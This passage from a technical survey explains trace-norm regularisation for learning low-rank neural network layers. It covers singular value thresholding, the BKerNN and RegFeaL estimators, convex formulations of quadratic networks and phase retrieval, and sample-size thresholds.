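This minimisation has an exact solution. Expanding the square gives ½‖X‖_F² − tr(X'Y) + ½‖Y‖_F², and only the middle term depends on the singular vectors of X. By von Neumann's inequality, the best choice is to give X the same singular vectors as Y. If Y has singular values y_i and X has singular values s_i, what remains is a separate problem for each i: minimise ½(s_i − y_i)² + τs_i over s_i ≥ 0. The derivative is s_i − y_i + τ, so the solution is

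s_i = max(0, y_i − τ).

Cai, Candès and Shen (2008) prove the same formula in *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix Completion* by checking the optimality condition on the gradient. The operation, called soft-thresholding, subtracts τ from every singular value and sets any negative results to zero.

Suppose Y has singular values 5, 2 and 0.4, and τ = 1. The table compares the result with those for two other penalties of the same weight.

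| Penalty added to ½‖X − Y‖_F² | Singular values of X | Rank of X |
|---|---|---|
| Trace norm, ‖X‖_tr | 4, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Squared norm, ½‖X‖_F² | 2.5, 1, 0.2 | 3 |
| Rank | 5, 2, 0 | 2 |

The squared-norm penalty halves every singular value, so it subtracts the most from the largest and never removes a direction. The trace norm removes the direction with the smallest singular value, but it also subtracts 1 from each of the two it keeps, a bias discussed in a later section. A rank penalty leaves the large singular values unchanged, but its solution is discontinuous, because it keeps a singular value just above 1.41 in full and deletes one just below.

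Most of the computation goes into a singular value decomposition at every step. Only the singular values above τ matter, and iterative routines such as the Lanczos method can compute those without the rest. With such a routine, Cai and colleagues filled in the missing entries of a 30,000 by 30,000 matrix in 17 minutes on a desktop computer, at a time when a leading general-purpose solver could handle only about 100 by 100. They relied on the matrix Y being sparse. Network weights are not sparse, but first layers are usually much smaller than the matrix they completed. In their experiments, the rank of the iterates never fell from one step to the next, but they could not prove that this holds in general. *Convergence Analysis of the Inexact Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm* (2026) studies the method's convergence when the Lanczos process supplies only an approximate decomposition.

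### Writing the trace norm as a minimum

Two other forms of the trace norm avoid the decomposition or make it easier to use. The first involves factorisations of W:

‖W‖_tr = min ½(‖U‖_F² + ‖V‖_F²) over all U and V with UV' = W.

Here U has d rows, V has m rows, and both have the same number of columns, which must be at least the rank of W. To attain the minimum, let the columns of U be √σ_i u_i and those of V be √σ_i v_i. Both squared norms then equal σ_1 + ... + σ_r. No factorisation does better, because for any Y with ‖Y‖_op ≤ 1,

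tr(Y'UV') ≤ ‖U‖_F ‖YV‖_F ≤ ‖U‖_F ‖V‖_F ≤ ½(‖U‖_F² + ‖V‖_F²),

and the largest value of the left side is the trace norm. When W is the single number 4, the factors 4 and 1 cost ½(16 + 1) = 8.5, whereas 2 and 2 cost ½(4 + 4) = 4. A squared penalty on each of the two factors thus becomes an unsquared penalty on their product.

For the bottleneck W = UV' in the previous section, adding weight decay of ½λ(‖U‖_F² + ‖V‖_F²) to the empirical risk gives the same minimum as adding λ‖W‖_tr, provided that the bottleneck is at least as wide as the rank of the best W. The same equivalence explains what weight decay does to stacked linear layers, which a later section covers. The factored problem is smooth and doesn't require a singular value decomposition, but it is not convex in U and V together, even if the loss is convex in W.

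Fazel and colleagues used a closely related form. The trace norm of W is at most t exactly when there are symmetric matrices A and B such that tr(A) + tr(B) ≤ 2t and the block matrix with rows (A, W) and (W', B) has no negative eigenvalues. The matrices A = UU' and B = VV' have this property. The problem then becomes a semidefinite programme, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve.

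The second form introduces a symmetric d by d matrix Λ with positive eigenvalues:

‖W‖_tr = min ½(Σ_j w_j'Λ⁻¹w_j + tr(Λ)) over all such Λ.

This expression follows from the first. Let U = Λ^(1/2) and V' = Λ^(−1/2)W, so that UV' = W. Their squared norms are tr(Λ) and Σ_j w_j'Λ⁻¹w_j, so the expression is never below the trace norm. If W has full rank, Λ = (WW')^(1/2) gives equality. Otherwise this Λ is not invertible, and the expression can approach the trace norm but not reach it.

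For a fixed Λ, the penalty is a sum of quadratic functions, one for each neuron's weights. If W has singular values 5, 2 and 0.4, the best Λ has these as its eigenvalues. A unit of squared weight then adds ½ × 1/5 = 0.1 to the penalty in the first direction and ½ × 1/0.4 = 1.25 in the third. The penalty per unit is therefore lower in directions where the weights are already large.

This suggests an algorithm that alternates between two steps. The first holds Λ fixed and fits the weights under the quadratic penalty, which is the same as ordinary weight decay on a network whose inputs are Λ^(1/2)x. The second holds W fixed and sets Λ to (WW')^(1/2). Argyriou, Evgeniou and Pontil (2008), in *Convex Multi-Task Feature Learning*, use a version with the constraint tr(Λ) ≤ 1, for which the minimum of Σ_j w_j'Λ⁻¹w_j over Λ is the square of the trace norm. Once Λ is zero along some direction, the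 weights stay zero along it in every later iteration. To prevent this, they add a small multiple of the identity, εI, to WW' before taking the square root. For convex losses, they prove that the algorithm converges to the minimum of this slightly altered problem, and that these minima approach a solution of the original problem as ε tends to zero. In practice, 20 to 100 iterations were usually enough.

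### Comparison with the group lasso

The group lasso is a better-known penalty that also sets weights to zero in groups. On the first layer, it is the sum of the lengths of the rows of W. Row i holds every neuron's weight on input i, so when the penalty sets a row to zero, the network no longer uses that input.

Restricting Λ in the second form to diagonal matrices turns the trace norm into the group lasso. If Λ has diagonal entries l_i and row i of W has length r_i, the expression is ½Σ_i(r_i²/l_i + l_i). The minimum is at l_i = r_i, which gives Σ_i r_i. A minimum over fewer matrices cannot be lower, so the group lasso penalty is at least as large as the trace norm.

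The table shows what four penalties charge for two neurons with weight vectors of length one, where P is again (1, 2, −2)'/3.

| Weight vectors | Sum of squares | Group lasso | Trace norm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and −P | 2 | 2.36 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The sum of squares is the same for all three networks. The group lasso penalty is larger for the first network, which uses one direction, than for the third, which uses two, because the first network's single direction involves all three inputs. The trace norm is the same for the first and second networks because rotating the inputs does not change the singular values.

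The better penalty depends on the function. If the function involves only a few of the inputs, the group lasso can identify them, and there is no need to measure the others in future. A low-rank first layer generally still uses every input.

Unlike rank, both penalties depend on the units of the inputs. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies that input by 1,000, so weights a thousandth as large give the same function, and the penalty on them almost vanishes. One should therefore put the inputs on a common scale before applying the trace norm.

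### Origins of the method

The method came from control engineering, where engineers looking for a low-rank symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues had found that minimising its trace worked surprisingly well. For such a matrix the trace equals the sum of the singular values, and Fazel and colleagues extended the method to matrices of any shape by minimising that sum. They tested it on system approximation, where the rank corresponds to the number of internal states a model needs. Given the responses of an eighth-order system at 128 frequencies, the method found a sixth-order model that matched all of them to within 0.05.

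The next application was recommendation systems, where the matrix holds users' film ratings and most entries are missing. A standard approach was to fit a product UV' in which U and V have few columns. Srebro, Rennie and Jaakkola, in *Maximum-Margin Matrix Factorization*, allowed any number of columns and instead limited the size of the entries in U and V, which amounts to limiting the trace norm. On ratings of 100 films by 100 users, their approach had a lower average error than the methods they compared it with. The trace norm accounts for only part of this result, since cross-validation selected a related penalty, the max-norm, in seven of eight cases. The max-norm limits the longest rows of U and V, whereas the trace norm limits their average size. Solving one such problem with a semidefinite solver took between half an hour and nine hours. Rennie and Srebro, in *Fast Maximum Margin Matrix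 Factorization for Collaborative Prediction*, later replaced the solver with a gradient method that could handle large collections of ratings.

Multi-task learning is the closest precedent for networks. Argyriou and colleagues fitted many linear regressions at once, with one column of W for each task, assuming that the tasks depend on the same few combinations of the inputs. One simulation had 200 tasks with five training examples each, and five of the 11 inputs mattered. Their method found five important features, and fitting the tasks jointly gave clearly lower errors than fitting each one separately. In their trials, learning combinations of inputs also worked better than selecting individual inputs.

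Replacing tasks with neurons keeps the penalty the same but changes the loss. Each task has its own responses and a linear prediction, so the loss is convex in W and the alternating algorithm has a global guarantee. Neurons contribute jointly to a single response through a nonlinear activation, so the guarantee no longer applies. Follain and Bach point out that biases add a further complication, because even a function of one direction may need many neurons with the same input weights and different biases. They therefore apply penalties of this kind to a different family of functions, in which each direction has its own flexible nonlinearity.

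## Two estimators that use the penalty

Follain and Bach developed two estimators that use the trace norm to learn a multiple-index model. The Brownian kernel neural network (BKerNN), published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, penalises the trace norm of the first-layer weights and learns each neuron's nonlinearity from the data. Their earlier method, RegFeaL, from *Nonparametric Linear Feature Learning in Regression Through Regularisation* (2023), applies a similar penalty to the gradients of the fitted function. BKerNN works better with many inputs, but one version of RegFeaL is a convex problem.

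### Repeated weight vectors in a ReLU network

Follain and Bach accept the argument for replacing a rank constraint on W with the trace norm, but object that an ordinary network wastes neurons because of its constant terms b_j.

A ReLU neuron is flat on one side of a kink and linear on the other along the direction of its weight vector, and the constant term sets the position of the kink. A piecewise linear function of one direction with ten kinks therefore needs at least ten neurons, all with weight vectors along the same line. Gradient descent has to find that direction separately for each neuron. Ten copies of the unit vector P form a rank-one matrix with trace norm √10 (about 3.16), compared with 1 for a single copy. For weight vectors of a given length, the penalty grows with the number of kinks in the link function, even if the function depends on only one direction.

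BKerNN needs only one weight vector for such a function. When Follain and Bach fitted three functions of a single input, BKerNN captured all three with one neuron, while a ReLU network fitted them poorly with five neurons and satisfactorily only with 32.

### The BKerNN model

BKerNN fits functions of the form

f(x) = c + (1/m) Σ_j g_j(w_j'x),

where c is a constant, each w_j has length one, and each g_j is an unknown function of one variable with g_j(0) = 0. The size of g_j, written ‖g_j‖, is the square root of the integral of its squared derivative. In its basic form, the method minimises the empirical risk plus λ times the average of the ‖g_j‖.

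A link function of several variables still needs several neurons, because f is a sum of functions of one variable. For example, z_1 z_2 = ¼(z_1 + z_2)² − ¼(z_1 − z_2)². But the weight vectors can all stay in the index space, so W can have rank k no matter how many neurons there are. A penalty that only limits the number of neurons would not exploit this low-rank structure.

For fixed weight vectors, fitting the g_j is a kernel ridge regression. The kernel measures how similar two projected inputs are, and here it is the Brownian kernel,

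k(a, b) = min(|a|, |b|) if a and b have the same sign, and 0 otherwise.

The kernel k(a, b) is the covariance of Brownian motion at times a and b. For example, k(2, b) is zero up to b = 0, rises to 2 at b = 2 and stays there. It equals σ(b) − σ(b − 2), where σ is the ReLU. The best g_j is a weighted sum of such functions, one for each observation, so it is piecewise linear and can have a kink at every projected observation w_j'x_i. A single BKerNN neuron can therefore replace about n ReLU neurons that share a weight vector but have different constant terms.

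The learned nonlinearity also allows rougher functions. In one dimension, the norm for ReLU networks is finite only if the second derivative is integrable, whereas BKerNN needs only a square-integrable first derivative. For example, on a bounded interval around zero, |z|^(3/4) meets the BKerNN condition but not the ReLU one.

### From unit vectors to a trace norm

Weight vectors of length one cannot show which neurons matter, so the next step gives them lengths. It uses the same device as the second form of the trace norm in the previous section:

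‖g_j‖ = min ½(‖g_j‖²/β_j + β_j) over all β_j > 0.

For fixed β_j the penalty is quadratic, and the problem is kernel ridge regression with the kernel (1/m) Σ_j β_j k(w_j'x, w_j'z) for two inputs x and z. The Brownian kernel satisfies βk(a, b) = k(βa, βb) for β > 0, a property known as positive homogeneity. So β_j can move inside the kernel and become the length of w_j. With squared error, the problem is then to minimise

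(1/2n)‖y − Kθ − c1‖² + (λ/2)θ'Kθ + λΩ(W)

over W, c and a vector θ of n coefficients. Here y holds the responses, 1 is a vector of ones, and K is the n by n matrix with entries (1/m) Σ_j k(w_j'x_i, w_j'x_l).

The derivation gives the basic penalty Ω(W) = (1/2m) Σ_j ‖w_j‖, which depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors. To favour few directions, Follain and Bach replace it with what they call the feature penalty:

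Ω(W) = ½ tr(((1/m) Σ_j w_j w_j')^(1/2)) = ‖W‖_tr/(2√m).

Dividing by √m means copying every neuron leaves the penalty unchanged. Suppose the weight vectors have length one and are split equally among k orthogonal directions. Then W has k singular values of √(m/k), and the feature penalty is √k/2. The feature penalty is therefore 0.5 for one direction, 1.12 for five and 2.24 for 20, while the basic penalty is 0.5 in every case.

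The term θ'Kθ also solves the scaling problem that free output weights cause in a ReLU network. In BKerNN, dividing W by 100 divides K by 100, so θ must be 100 times larger to give the same fit, which multiplies θ'Kθ by 100. At the best scale, the two penalty terms are equal.

Follain and Bach also offer a group-lasso version of the penalty, and concave variants that a later section discusses.

### The algorithm

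For a given W, let G(W) be the minimum over θ and c of the first two terms of the objective. The algorithm minimises G(W) + λΩ(W) as follows.

1. Draw the entries of W from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d, so that each column has length of about one.
2. Compute K and solve the ridge regression exactly. If K̃ and ỹ are the centred versions of K and y, the solution is θ = (K̃ + nλI)⁻¹ỹ, and c is the mean of y − Kθ.
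3. Compute the gradient of G with respect to every w_j.
4. Take a gradient step of size γ, then soft-threshold the singular values of the result, subtracting λγ/(2√m) from each.
5. Check the step size. The first trial is 1.5 times the previous γ. While G at the new W exceeds its linear approximation from the old W plus the squared distance moved divided by 2γ, halve γ and repeat step 4. Then return to step 2.

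The gradient in step 3 has a simple form:

∂G/∂w_j = (λ/4m) Σ_i Σ_l θ_i θ_l sign(w_j'(x_i − x_l)) (x_i − x_l).

By the formula in step 2, θ_i equals the residual of observation i divided by nλ. For each pair of observations, the corresponding term in the sum moves w_j so that their projections are further apart if their residuals have opposite signs, and closer together if the signs are the same. The weight vectors therefore turn towards directions that separate inputs with different responses, and the thresholding removes directions in which this effect is weak.

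Step 2 takes on the order of n³ + n²d operations, and the thresholding takes on the order of md min(m, d). With 400 observations, 50 inputs and 100 neurons, n³ is 64 million and md min(m, d) is 250,000. The trace norm therefore adds little computation compared with solving the linear system, and each halving of γ requires solving a new system. With 4,000 observations, n³ would be 64 billion, so larger problems need an approximation to K, such as the Nyström method, which builds it from a subset of the observations.

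For losses other than squared error, step 2 generally has no closed form and needs an iterative solver.

### What is convex in BKerNN

Whether a term is convex depends on how we average two networks. We can average their weight matrices entry by entry, or pool their neurons into one larger network. If we pool the neurons, the variable is the distribution of the weight vectors, which is also the natural way to describe an infinitely wide network.

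| Term | In the weight matrix W | In the distribution of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted loss G | not convex | convex |
| Basic penalty | convex | linear |
| Feature penalty (trace norm) | convex | concave |

The fitted loss is not convex in W, for much the same reason as in an ordinary network. The weight vectors P and −P give the same kernel, but their average is zero, which gives a constant prediction. Pooling the neurons of two networks averages their kernel matrices instead of their weights, and G is a convex function of the kernel matrix K.

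The feature penalty behaves in the opposite way. Suppose every neuron in one network has the weight vector (1, 0) and every neuron in another has (0, 1). Each network has a penalty of 0.5, but pooling their neurons in equal proportion gives a network with two directions and a penalty of 0.71. A different formula would not remove the conflict, because a penalty that is convex in the distribution of neurons could give the pooled network at most 0.5, the average of the two. It therefore could not discourage using a second direction in this case.

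The best available argument for reaching a global minimum relies on convexity in the distribution. Chizat and Bach showed that, under certain conditions, gradient descent with infinitely many neurons and infinitely small steps converges to the global minimum. Their result also requires each neuron's contribution to be positively homogeneous in its weights. With the Brownian kernel, a neuron with weight vector 2w contributes as much to K and to the basic penalty as two neurons with weight vector w. Gradient descent can then shift importance from one direction to another by changing the lengths of the weight vectors. Gaussian and exponential kernels lack this homogeneity, and in one simulation they led to worse predictions.

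The argument is informal even for the basic penalty. Follain and Bach say they cannot apply the theorem because the contributions are not differentiable at w = 0, and they leave a proof open. For the trace norm, the convexity condition fails. Their risk bounds also cover only the basic penalty. They report that this penalty works less well in practice than the others, so they do not recommend the version with the best theoretical support.

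It is also unclear whether solving the ridge regression exactly at each step helps. Huang and colleagues note that BKerNN adapts what they call variable projection, which alternates an exact fit with a gradient step on the projection. In their tests of hyper-kernel ridge regression, replacing the exact fit with a few gradient steps was more stable and gave better final results. In support of the exact fit, Follain and Bach cite Marion and Berthier, who proved that in a simple problem with one input, a network reaches the optimum if its output layer learns much faster than its first layer. An exact fit is the limiting case. The two findings concern different models, and neither settles whether an exact fit is better for BKerNN. The convergence theorem of Huang and colleagues does not apply to BKerNN because it requires an analytic kernel, and the Brownian kernel has kinks.

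In *Brownian Kernel Ladders*, Mohammadigohari, Di Fatta and colleagues (2026) extend the construction to more layers by replacing the linear projections w'x with functions from the previous layer. With a single nonlinear layer, their kernel is the same as BKerNN's. They prove that the penalised problem has a minimiser even when the distributions at all layers are free to vary, but the proof does not give a way to find it. Their penalty measures the size of the function, so it does not specifically favour few directions.

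### RegFeaL's penalty on gradients

RegFeaL applies the same relaxation to the gradient outer product matrix C_f, whose rank is the index rank of f. Its penalty is the trace norm of the d by n matrix G_f, whose columns are the gradients of f at n inputs, each divided by √n. Since G_f G_f^T is C_f for those inputs, the penalty equals tr(C_f^(1/2)). The gradient is linear in f, so G_f is too, and the penalty is convex in f.

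This penalty alone does not make f smooth enough. In two or more dimensions, a function can pass through every observation using narrow spikes whose average squared slope is arbitrarily small. Earlier work that penalised derivatives at the observations needed a second penalty for smoothness, with its own tuning parameter. Follain and Bach instead build smoothness into the matrix.

They expand f in products of Hermite polynomials,

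f(x) = Σ_α f̂(α) H_α(x), where H_α(x) = h_(α_1)(x_1) × ... × h_(α_d)(x_d).

Here α is a list of d degrees, one for each input, and h_j is the Hermite polynomial of degree j, scaled to have mean square one when its input is standard Gaussian. The derivative of h_j is √j h_(j−1), so the coefficients of f give those of its gradient directly. RegFeaL replaces C_f with the d by d matrix M_f, whose (a, b) entry is

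Σ_α √((α_a + 1)(α_b + 1)) f̂(α + e_a) f̂(α + e_b) / c_(|α|+1).

In this formula, e_a adds one to the degree in input a, |α| is the total degree, and the c_j are positive constants. If every c_j equals one, M_f is C_f for standard Gaussian inputs. Choosing c_j = ρ^j with ρ between 0 and 1 penalizes high-degree terms more heavily, which enforces smoothness. The Gaussian distribution is only used to define the polynomials, so the inputs can have another distribution.

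The penalty is tr(M_f^(1/2)). The table shows its value for two functions of two inputs, with c_2 = 1.

| Function | Eigenvalues of M_f | tr(M_f) | tr(M_f^(1/2)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 x_2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ((x_1 + x_2)²/2 − 1)/√2 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 1.41 |

Both functions have the same mean squared slope, tr(M_f), but the second varies only in the direction (1, 1) and has a lower penalty.

### Alternating a regression with a rotation

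The constants c_j depend only on the total degree, so rotating the inputs rotates M_f and leaves its eigenvalues unchanged. If R is the matrix of eigenvectors of M_f, then M_f becomes diagonal in the coordinates R'x. The function depends only on the rotated coordinates with nonzero diagonal entries, so learning directions reduces to selecting variables after the right rotation.

To find that rotation, RegFeaL uses the identity

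(tr(M_f^(1/2)))² = min tr(Λ⁻¹M_f) over symmetric positive definite Λ with trace 1,

where the minimum may only be approached if M_f is singular. Argyriou and colleagues used the same form for multi-task learning. With a convex loss, squaring the penalty only changes which penalty level μ gives which solution. Write Λ = R diag(η) R', where η holds the eigenvalues of Λ. The algorithm starts with every η_a equal to 1/d and alternates two steps.

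1. With Λ fixed, fit f by kernel ridge regression on the rotated inputs R'x. The penalty on the squared coefficient of H_α is μ Σ_a (α_a/η_a)/c_|α|, plus a very small term for numerical stability.
2. With f fixed, compute M_f. Its eigenvectors become the new R, and each η_a becomes the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the square roots.

As in the alternating algorithm for the trace norm, the next regression penalizes weak directions more heavily. For eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, the new η is about (0.91, 0.09), so the penalty on a term that uses the weaker direction is ten times the penalty on the same term in the stronger one. Follain and Bach report that fewer than ten iterations are typically enough. The user does not have to specify k, because the final η shows how many directions matter. In one experiment, they counted the directions whose share of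 the penalty was at least 1/d, its starting value.

The exact kernel is an infinite sum over α, and even truncating it at total degree four leaves 10,626 Hermite terms in 20 inputs and about 4.6 million in 100 inputs. RegFeaL therefore samples terms at random and reweights them. At each iteration it divides the directions into two groups at the largest gap in η and samples mostly from terms that involve the more important group. Besides the regression, each iteration includes an eigendecomposition of M_f, which takes on the order of d³ operations.

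Follain and Bach define a family of penalties, (tr(M_f^(r/2)))^(1/r), in which r = 1 gives the trace of the square root of M_f. They state that the variable-selection version is convex for r ≥ 1. The version that learns directions is also convex for r = 1, because M_f equals FF' for a matrix F that is linear in the coefficients of f, so the penalty is the trace norm of F. With a convex loss, the problem is convex in f. In their experiments, however, they set r to 0.33, which makes the problem non-convex, so the algorithm can only seek a local minimum. The algorithm also relies on sampling, so it solves an approximate problem.

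### Penalising weights or gradients

A penalty on gradients depends only on the function f. Idle neurons, cancelling pairs and rescaled layers can change the trace norm of W without changing f, but they cannot affect M_f. The feature penalty in BKerNN is not directly determined by f, since it applies to one particular set of weight vectors.

RegFeaL's training problem is convex because f is linear in the coefficients of a fixed set of polynomials. Using gradients is not enough on its own. For a ReLU network, C_f is a complicated function of the weights, and training with a penalty on it would still be non-convex. The fixed set also makes RegFeaL scale badly, because it has to cover every direction in d dimensions. BKerNN avoids the large set by learning which projections to use, but this makes its loss non-convex.

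Even with Gaussian inputs, the error bound for RegFeaL grows exponentially with d for fixed ρ, because it contains the factor √(1 + (1 − ρ)^(−d)). For ρ = 1/2 and d = 20 this factor is 1,024, and because the bound falls as 1/√n, offsetting it would take about a million times as many observations. Setting ρ = 1/d = 1/20 reduces the factor to about 2, but it raises the penalty on a purely fourth-degree function from 4 times to 400 times what it would be with all c_j equal to one, and the bound is proportional to the penalty of the true function. Follain and Bach acknowledge that the method does not overcome the curse of dimensionality, and they later gave this as a reason for developing BKerNN, whose bounds do not grow exponentially with d.

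The two methods also suit different link functions. With c_j = ρ^j, RegFeaL's penalty is finite only if the Hermite coefficients shrink exponentially, so f must be infinitely differentiable. The running example f(x) = |P'x| has a kink, so its penalty is infinite for every ρ below 1, and RegFeaL can only approximate it. BKerNN represents this function exactly with one neuron. If the projected inputs lie between −3 and 3, the squared derivative is 1 over an interval of length 6, so the size of g is √6, or about 2.45.

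## Cases where the whole training problem becomes convex

BKerNN's loss is not convex because averaging two weight matrices does not average the functions they represent. With the squared activation σ(z) = z² and no biases, a change of variable removes this difficulty. The network computes

f(x) = Σ_j η_j (w_j'x)² = x'Mx, where M = Σ_j η_j w_j w_j'.

The output is linear in the symmetric d by d matrix M, so averaging two such matrices averages the functions they define. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the empirical risk is therefore convex in M.

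The range of M is also the index space. The gradient of f is 2Mx, so C_f = 4M E[xx'] M, which has the same range as M if the inputs vary in every direction. Neurons that cancel each other contribute nothing to the sum that defines M, so M depends only on f, whereas W depends on which network represents f.

### Weight decay as a trace norm

Suppose every output weight η_j is fixed at 1 or −1. Many networks then give the same M, and the smallest sum of squared first-layer weights among them is the trace norm of M.

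The matrix w_j w_j' has a single non-zero singular value, ‖w_j‖². By the triangle inequality,

‖M‖_tr ≤ Σ_j ‖η_j w_j w_j'‖_tr = Σ_j ‖w_j‖²,

so no network can do better than the trace norm. To attain it, write M = Σ_i λ_i q_i q_i' with orthonormal eigenvectors q_i, and give neuron i the weights √|λ_i| q_i and the output weight sign(λ_i). The sum of squared weights is then Σ_i |λ_i| = ‖M‖_tr. This requires a neuron of the right sign for each non-zero eigenvalue, so d neurons of each sign are always enough. Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuclear Route*, give essentially this argument. Training W with weight decay λ‖W‖_F² thus has the same minimum as the convex problem

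minimise (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(y_i, x_i'Mx_i) + λ‖M‖_tr over symmetric M.

For example, f(x) = 2x_1x_2 corresponds to the matrix M with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose eigenvalues are 1 and −1. We can write f as (x_1 + x_2)² − x_1² − x_2², which uses three neurons and has a sum of squared weights of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Using the eigenvectors of M, we can also write it as ½(x_1 + x_2)² − ½(x_1 − x_2)², which uses two neurons and has a sum of squared weights of 2, equal to the trace norm of M.

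The penalty here is the trace norm of M, not of W. If every η_j is 1, then M = WW' and the eigenvalues of M are the squares of the singular values of W, so the trace norm of W is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of M. This sum is concave in M, just as BKerNN's feature penalty is concave in the distribution of neurons. In a quadratic network, penalizing the trace norm of W, as BKerNN does, would make the problem non-convex again.

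Ridge regression on the products x_i x_j is also convex, but it penalises ‖M‖_F² rather than the trace norm of M. Unlike the squared penalty, the trace norm favours functions that vary in few directions, as RegFeaL's penalty does.

### Training the output weights as well

The equivalence requires fixed output weights. If training also adjusts η_j, multiplying w_j by √t and dividing η_j by t leaves the function unchanged. In *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts*, Bartan and Pilanci (2021) show that when t is chosen to minimize weight decay on both layers, each neuron's penalty is proportional to (|η_j| ‖w_j‖²)^(2/3), and the sum of these penalties is not convex. They prove that the resulting training problem is NP-hard in the limit as the penalty strength goes to zero.

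Penalising the cubes |η_j|³ and ‖w_j‖³ instead of the squares changes the power from 2/3 to 1. The penalty on M is then the trace norm again, and d neurons are enough for a global minimum, so the choice of penalty can determine whether the problem is tractable.

Bartan and Pilanci extend the method to any activation of degree two, σ(z) = az² + bz + c. They require each w_j to have length one and penalise λ Σ_j |η_j|. The matrix to optimise now has d + 1 rows and columns, because it must also record the linear and constant terms:

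Z = Σ_j |η_j| (w_j, 1)(w_j, 1)',

where (w_j, 1) is the column vector w_j with a 1 appended. One such matrix collects the neurons with positive output weights and another collects those with negative ones. Each must have no negative eigenvalues, and the trace of its upper-left d by d block must equal its last diagonal entry, because w_j has length one. The penalty is λ times the sum of the two last entries, or λ/2 times the sum of the two trace norms.

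These constraints define a semidefinite programme. Bartan and Pilanci show that it is exact by decomposing any solution into neurons with weight vectors of length one. The number of neurons needed is the sum of the two ranks, at most 2(d + 1). In a test with 100 observations and 10 inputs, some runs of stochastic gradient descent on the original quadratic-network problem ended in a local minimum, while the convex programme found the global one.

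### Phase retrieval

The case of a single quadratic neuron is much older than this work on networks. In X-ray crystallography and other kinds of imaging, detectors record the intensity of a signal but not its phase. With real numbers, the problem is to find w from observations y_i = (w'x_i)², which lack the sign of w'x_i. Trying every combination of signs for n observations would take 2^n attempts.

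Candès, Strohmer and Voroninski (2011), in *PhaseLift*, replace w with M = ww' and

minimise tr(M) subject to x_i'Mx_i = y_i for all i, where M has no negative eigenvalues.

For positive semidefinite matrices, the trace is the trace norm. If the x_i are random directions and n is at least a constant times d log d, then with high probability the only solution is ww', which determines w up to its sign. For d = 1,000, d log d is about 6,900, whereas M has 500,500 free entries. With noisy observations, the error in M is at most a constant times the size of the noise.

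So few equations can be enough because the eigenvalues are constrained. Take w = (1, −1)/√2 and one observation with x = (1, 1), so that y = 0. This equation alone would leave two of the three entries of M free, but under the constraint x'Mx = 0 implies Mx = 0, so M must be a multiple of ww'. The set of allowed matrices has a sharp point at a low-rank matrix, and the matrices that satisfy the equations can meet the set only there.

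The guarantee for singular value projection in an earlier section does not cover these measurements. *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (2024) notes that the matrices x_i x_i' with Gaussian x_i do not satisfy the guarantee's assumption. For example, let M = vv' with v = x_1/‖x_1‖. The first measurement is then ‖x_1‖², which is about d, so it adds about d²/n to the mean squared measurement. For d = 1,000 and n = 10,000 that is 100, whereas the mean for a v chosen without looking at the data is about 3. Candès and colleagues therefore used absolute values of the measurements instead of squares in their proof.

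Yin and Xin (2014), in *PhaseLiftOff*, note that on the order of d observations are enough for trace minimisation. They propose penalising the trace minus the Frobenius norm, which is zero exactly when M has rank at most one. This method needed fewer observations in their simulations, but the penalty is not convex.

### Gradient descent on the weights

Semidefinite programmes become slow to solve when d is large, so gradient descent on W is preferable in practice. The problem is not convex in W, but a wide enough quadratic network has no bad local minima.

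Suppose every η_j is 1, and let F(M) be the empirical risk plus λ tr(M), so that training minimises F(WW'). Let S be the gradient of F at M = WW'. At a local minimum the gradient with respect to W is zero, which means SW = 0. Suppose also that the rank of W is less than m, so that Wv = 0 for some unit vector v. Adding tzv' to W, for any vector z of length d, changes M by exactly t²zz' and so changes F by about t²z'Sz. At a local minimum this change cannot be negative, so S has no negative eigenvalues. For any other matrix N without negative eigenvalues, convexity then gives

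F(N) ≥ F(M) + tr(S(N − M)) = F(M) + tr(SN) ≥ F(M).

The local minimum is therefore global. When m ≥ d, the only other possibility is that m = d and W is invertible. Then SW = 0 implies S = 0, and the same inequality applies.

In *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, Du and Lee (2018) prove that all local minima are global for any data set and any smooth convex loss when m ≥ d. They also show that the loss curves downwards in some direction at every saddle point, so gradient descent from a random start can escape. For narrower networks, they add a small random quadratic term to the objective. All local minima are then global with probability one if m(m + 1)/2 exceeds n. For example, 141 neurons are enough for 10,000 observations, regardless of d.

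*Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (2017) shows that there are no bad local minima when the fixed output weights have both signs. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (2018) shows that, for squared error with trained output weights and at least 2d + 1 neurons, some path leads from any starting point to a global minimum without raising the loss. This result is for training without weight decay, so it does not conflict with Bartan and Pilanci's NP-hardness theorem.

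### How many observations a quadratic network needs

Erba and colleagues calculate how well the global minimum predicts when the data come from a quadratic network with k neurons. The inputs are Gaussian, all output weights are positive, and m is at least d. Each activation has its mean subtracted, though *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a bias could do this instead. The results are exact in the limit where k grows in proportion to d and n in proportion to d². Their simulations with d between 50 and 300 agree closely with the theory.

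The table gives approximate thresholds for d = 100 and k = 20, with no noise and a penalty that tends to zero. The second threshold comes from solving their equations numerically.

| Event or quantity | Formula | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Free parameters in a target of rank k | kd − k²/2 | 1,800 |
| Trace-norm solution equals the target | no simple formula | 2,560 |
| Only one allowed matrix fits the data | (d² + 2kd − k²)/4 | 3,400 |
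| Free entries in a symmetric matrix | d(d + 1)/2 | 5,050 |

Between 2,560 and 3,400 observations, many matrices without negative eigenvalues fit the data perfectly, and the correct one has the smallest trace. The penalty is therefore necessary in this range, even though it is vanishingly small. Above 3,400 observations, the data and the eigenvalue constraint are enough without the penalty. When k is a very small fraction of d, the trace-norm solution is correct from about 3kd observations, which is about three times the number of free parameters.

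None of these thresholds depends on the number of neurons m, provided m is at least d. The prediction error does not depend on m either, if λ is scaled to match, so a network can have far more weights than observations without predicting worse.

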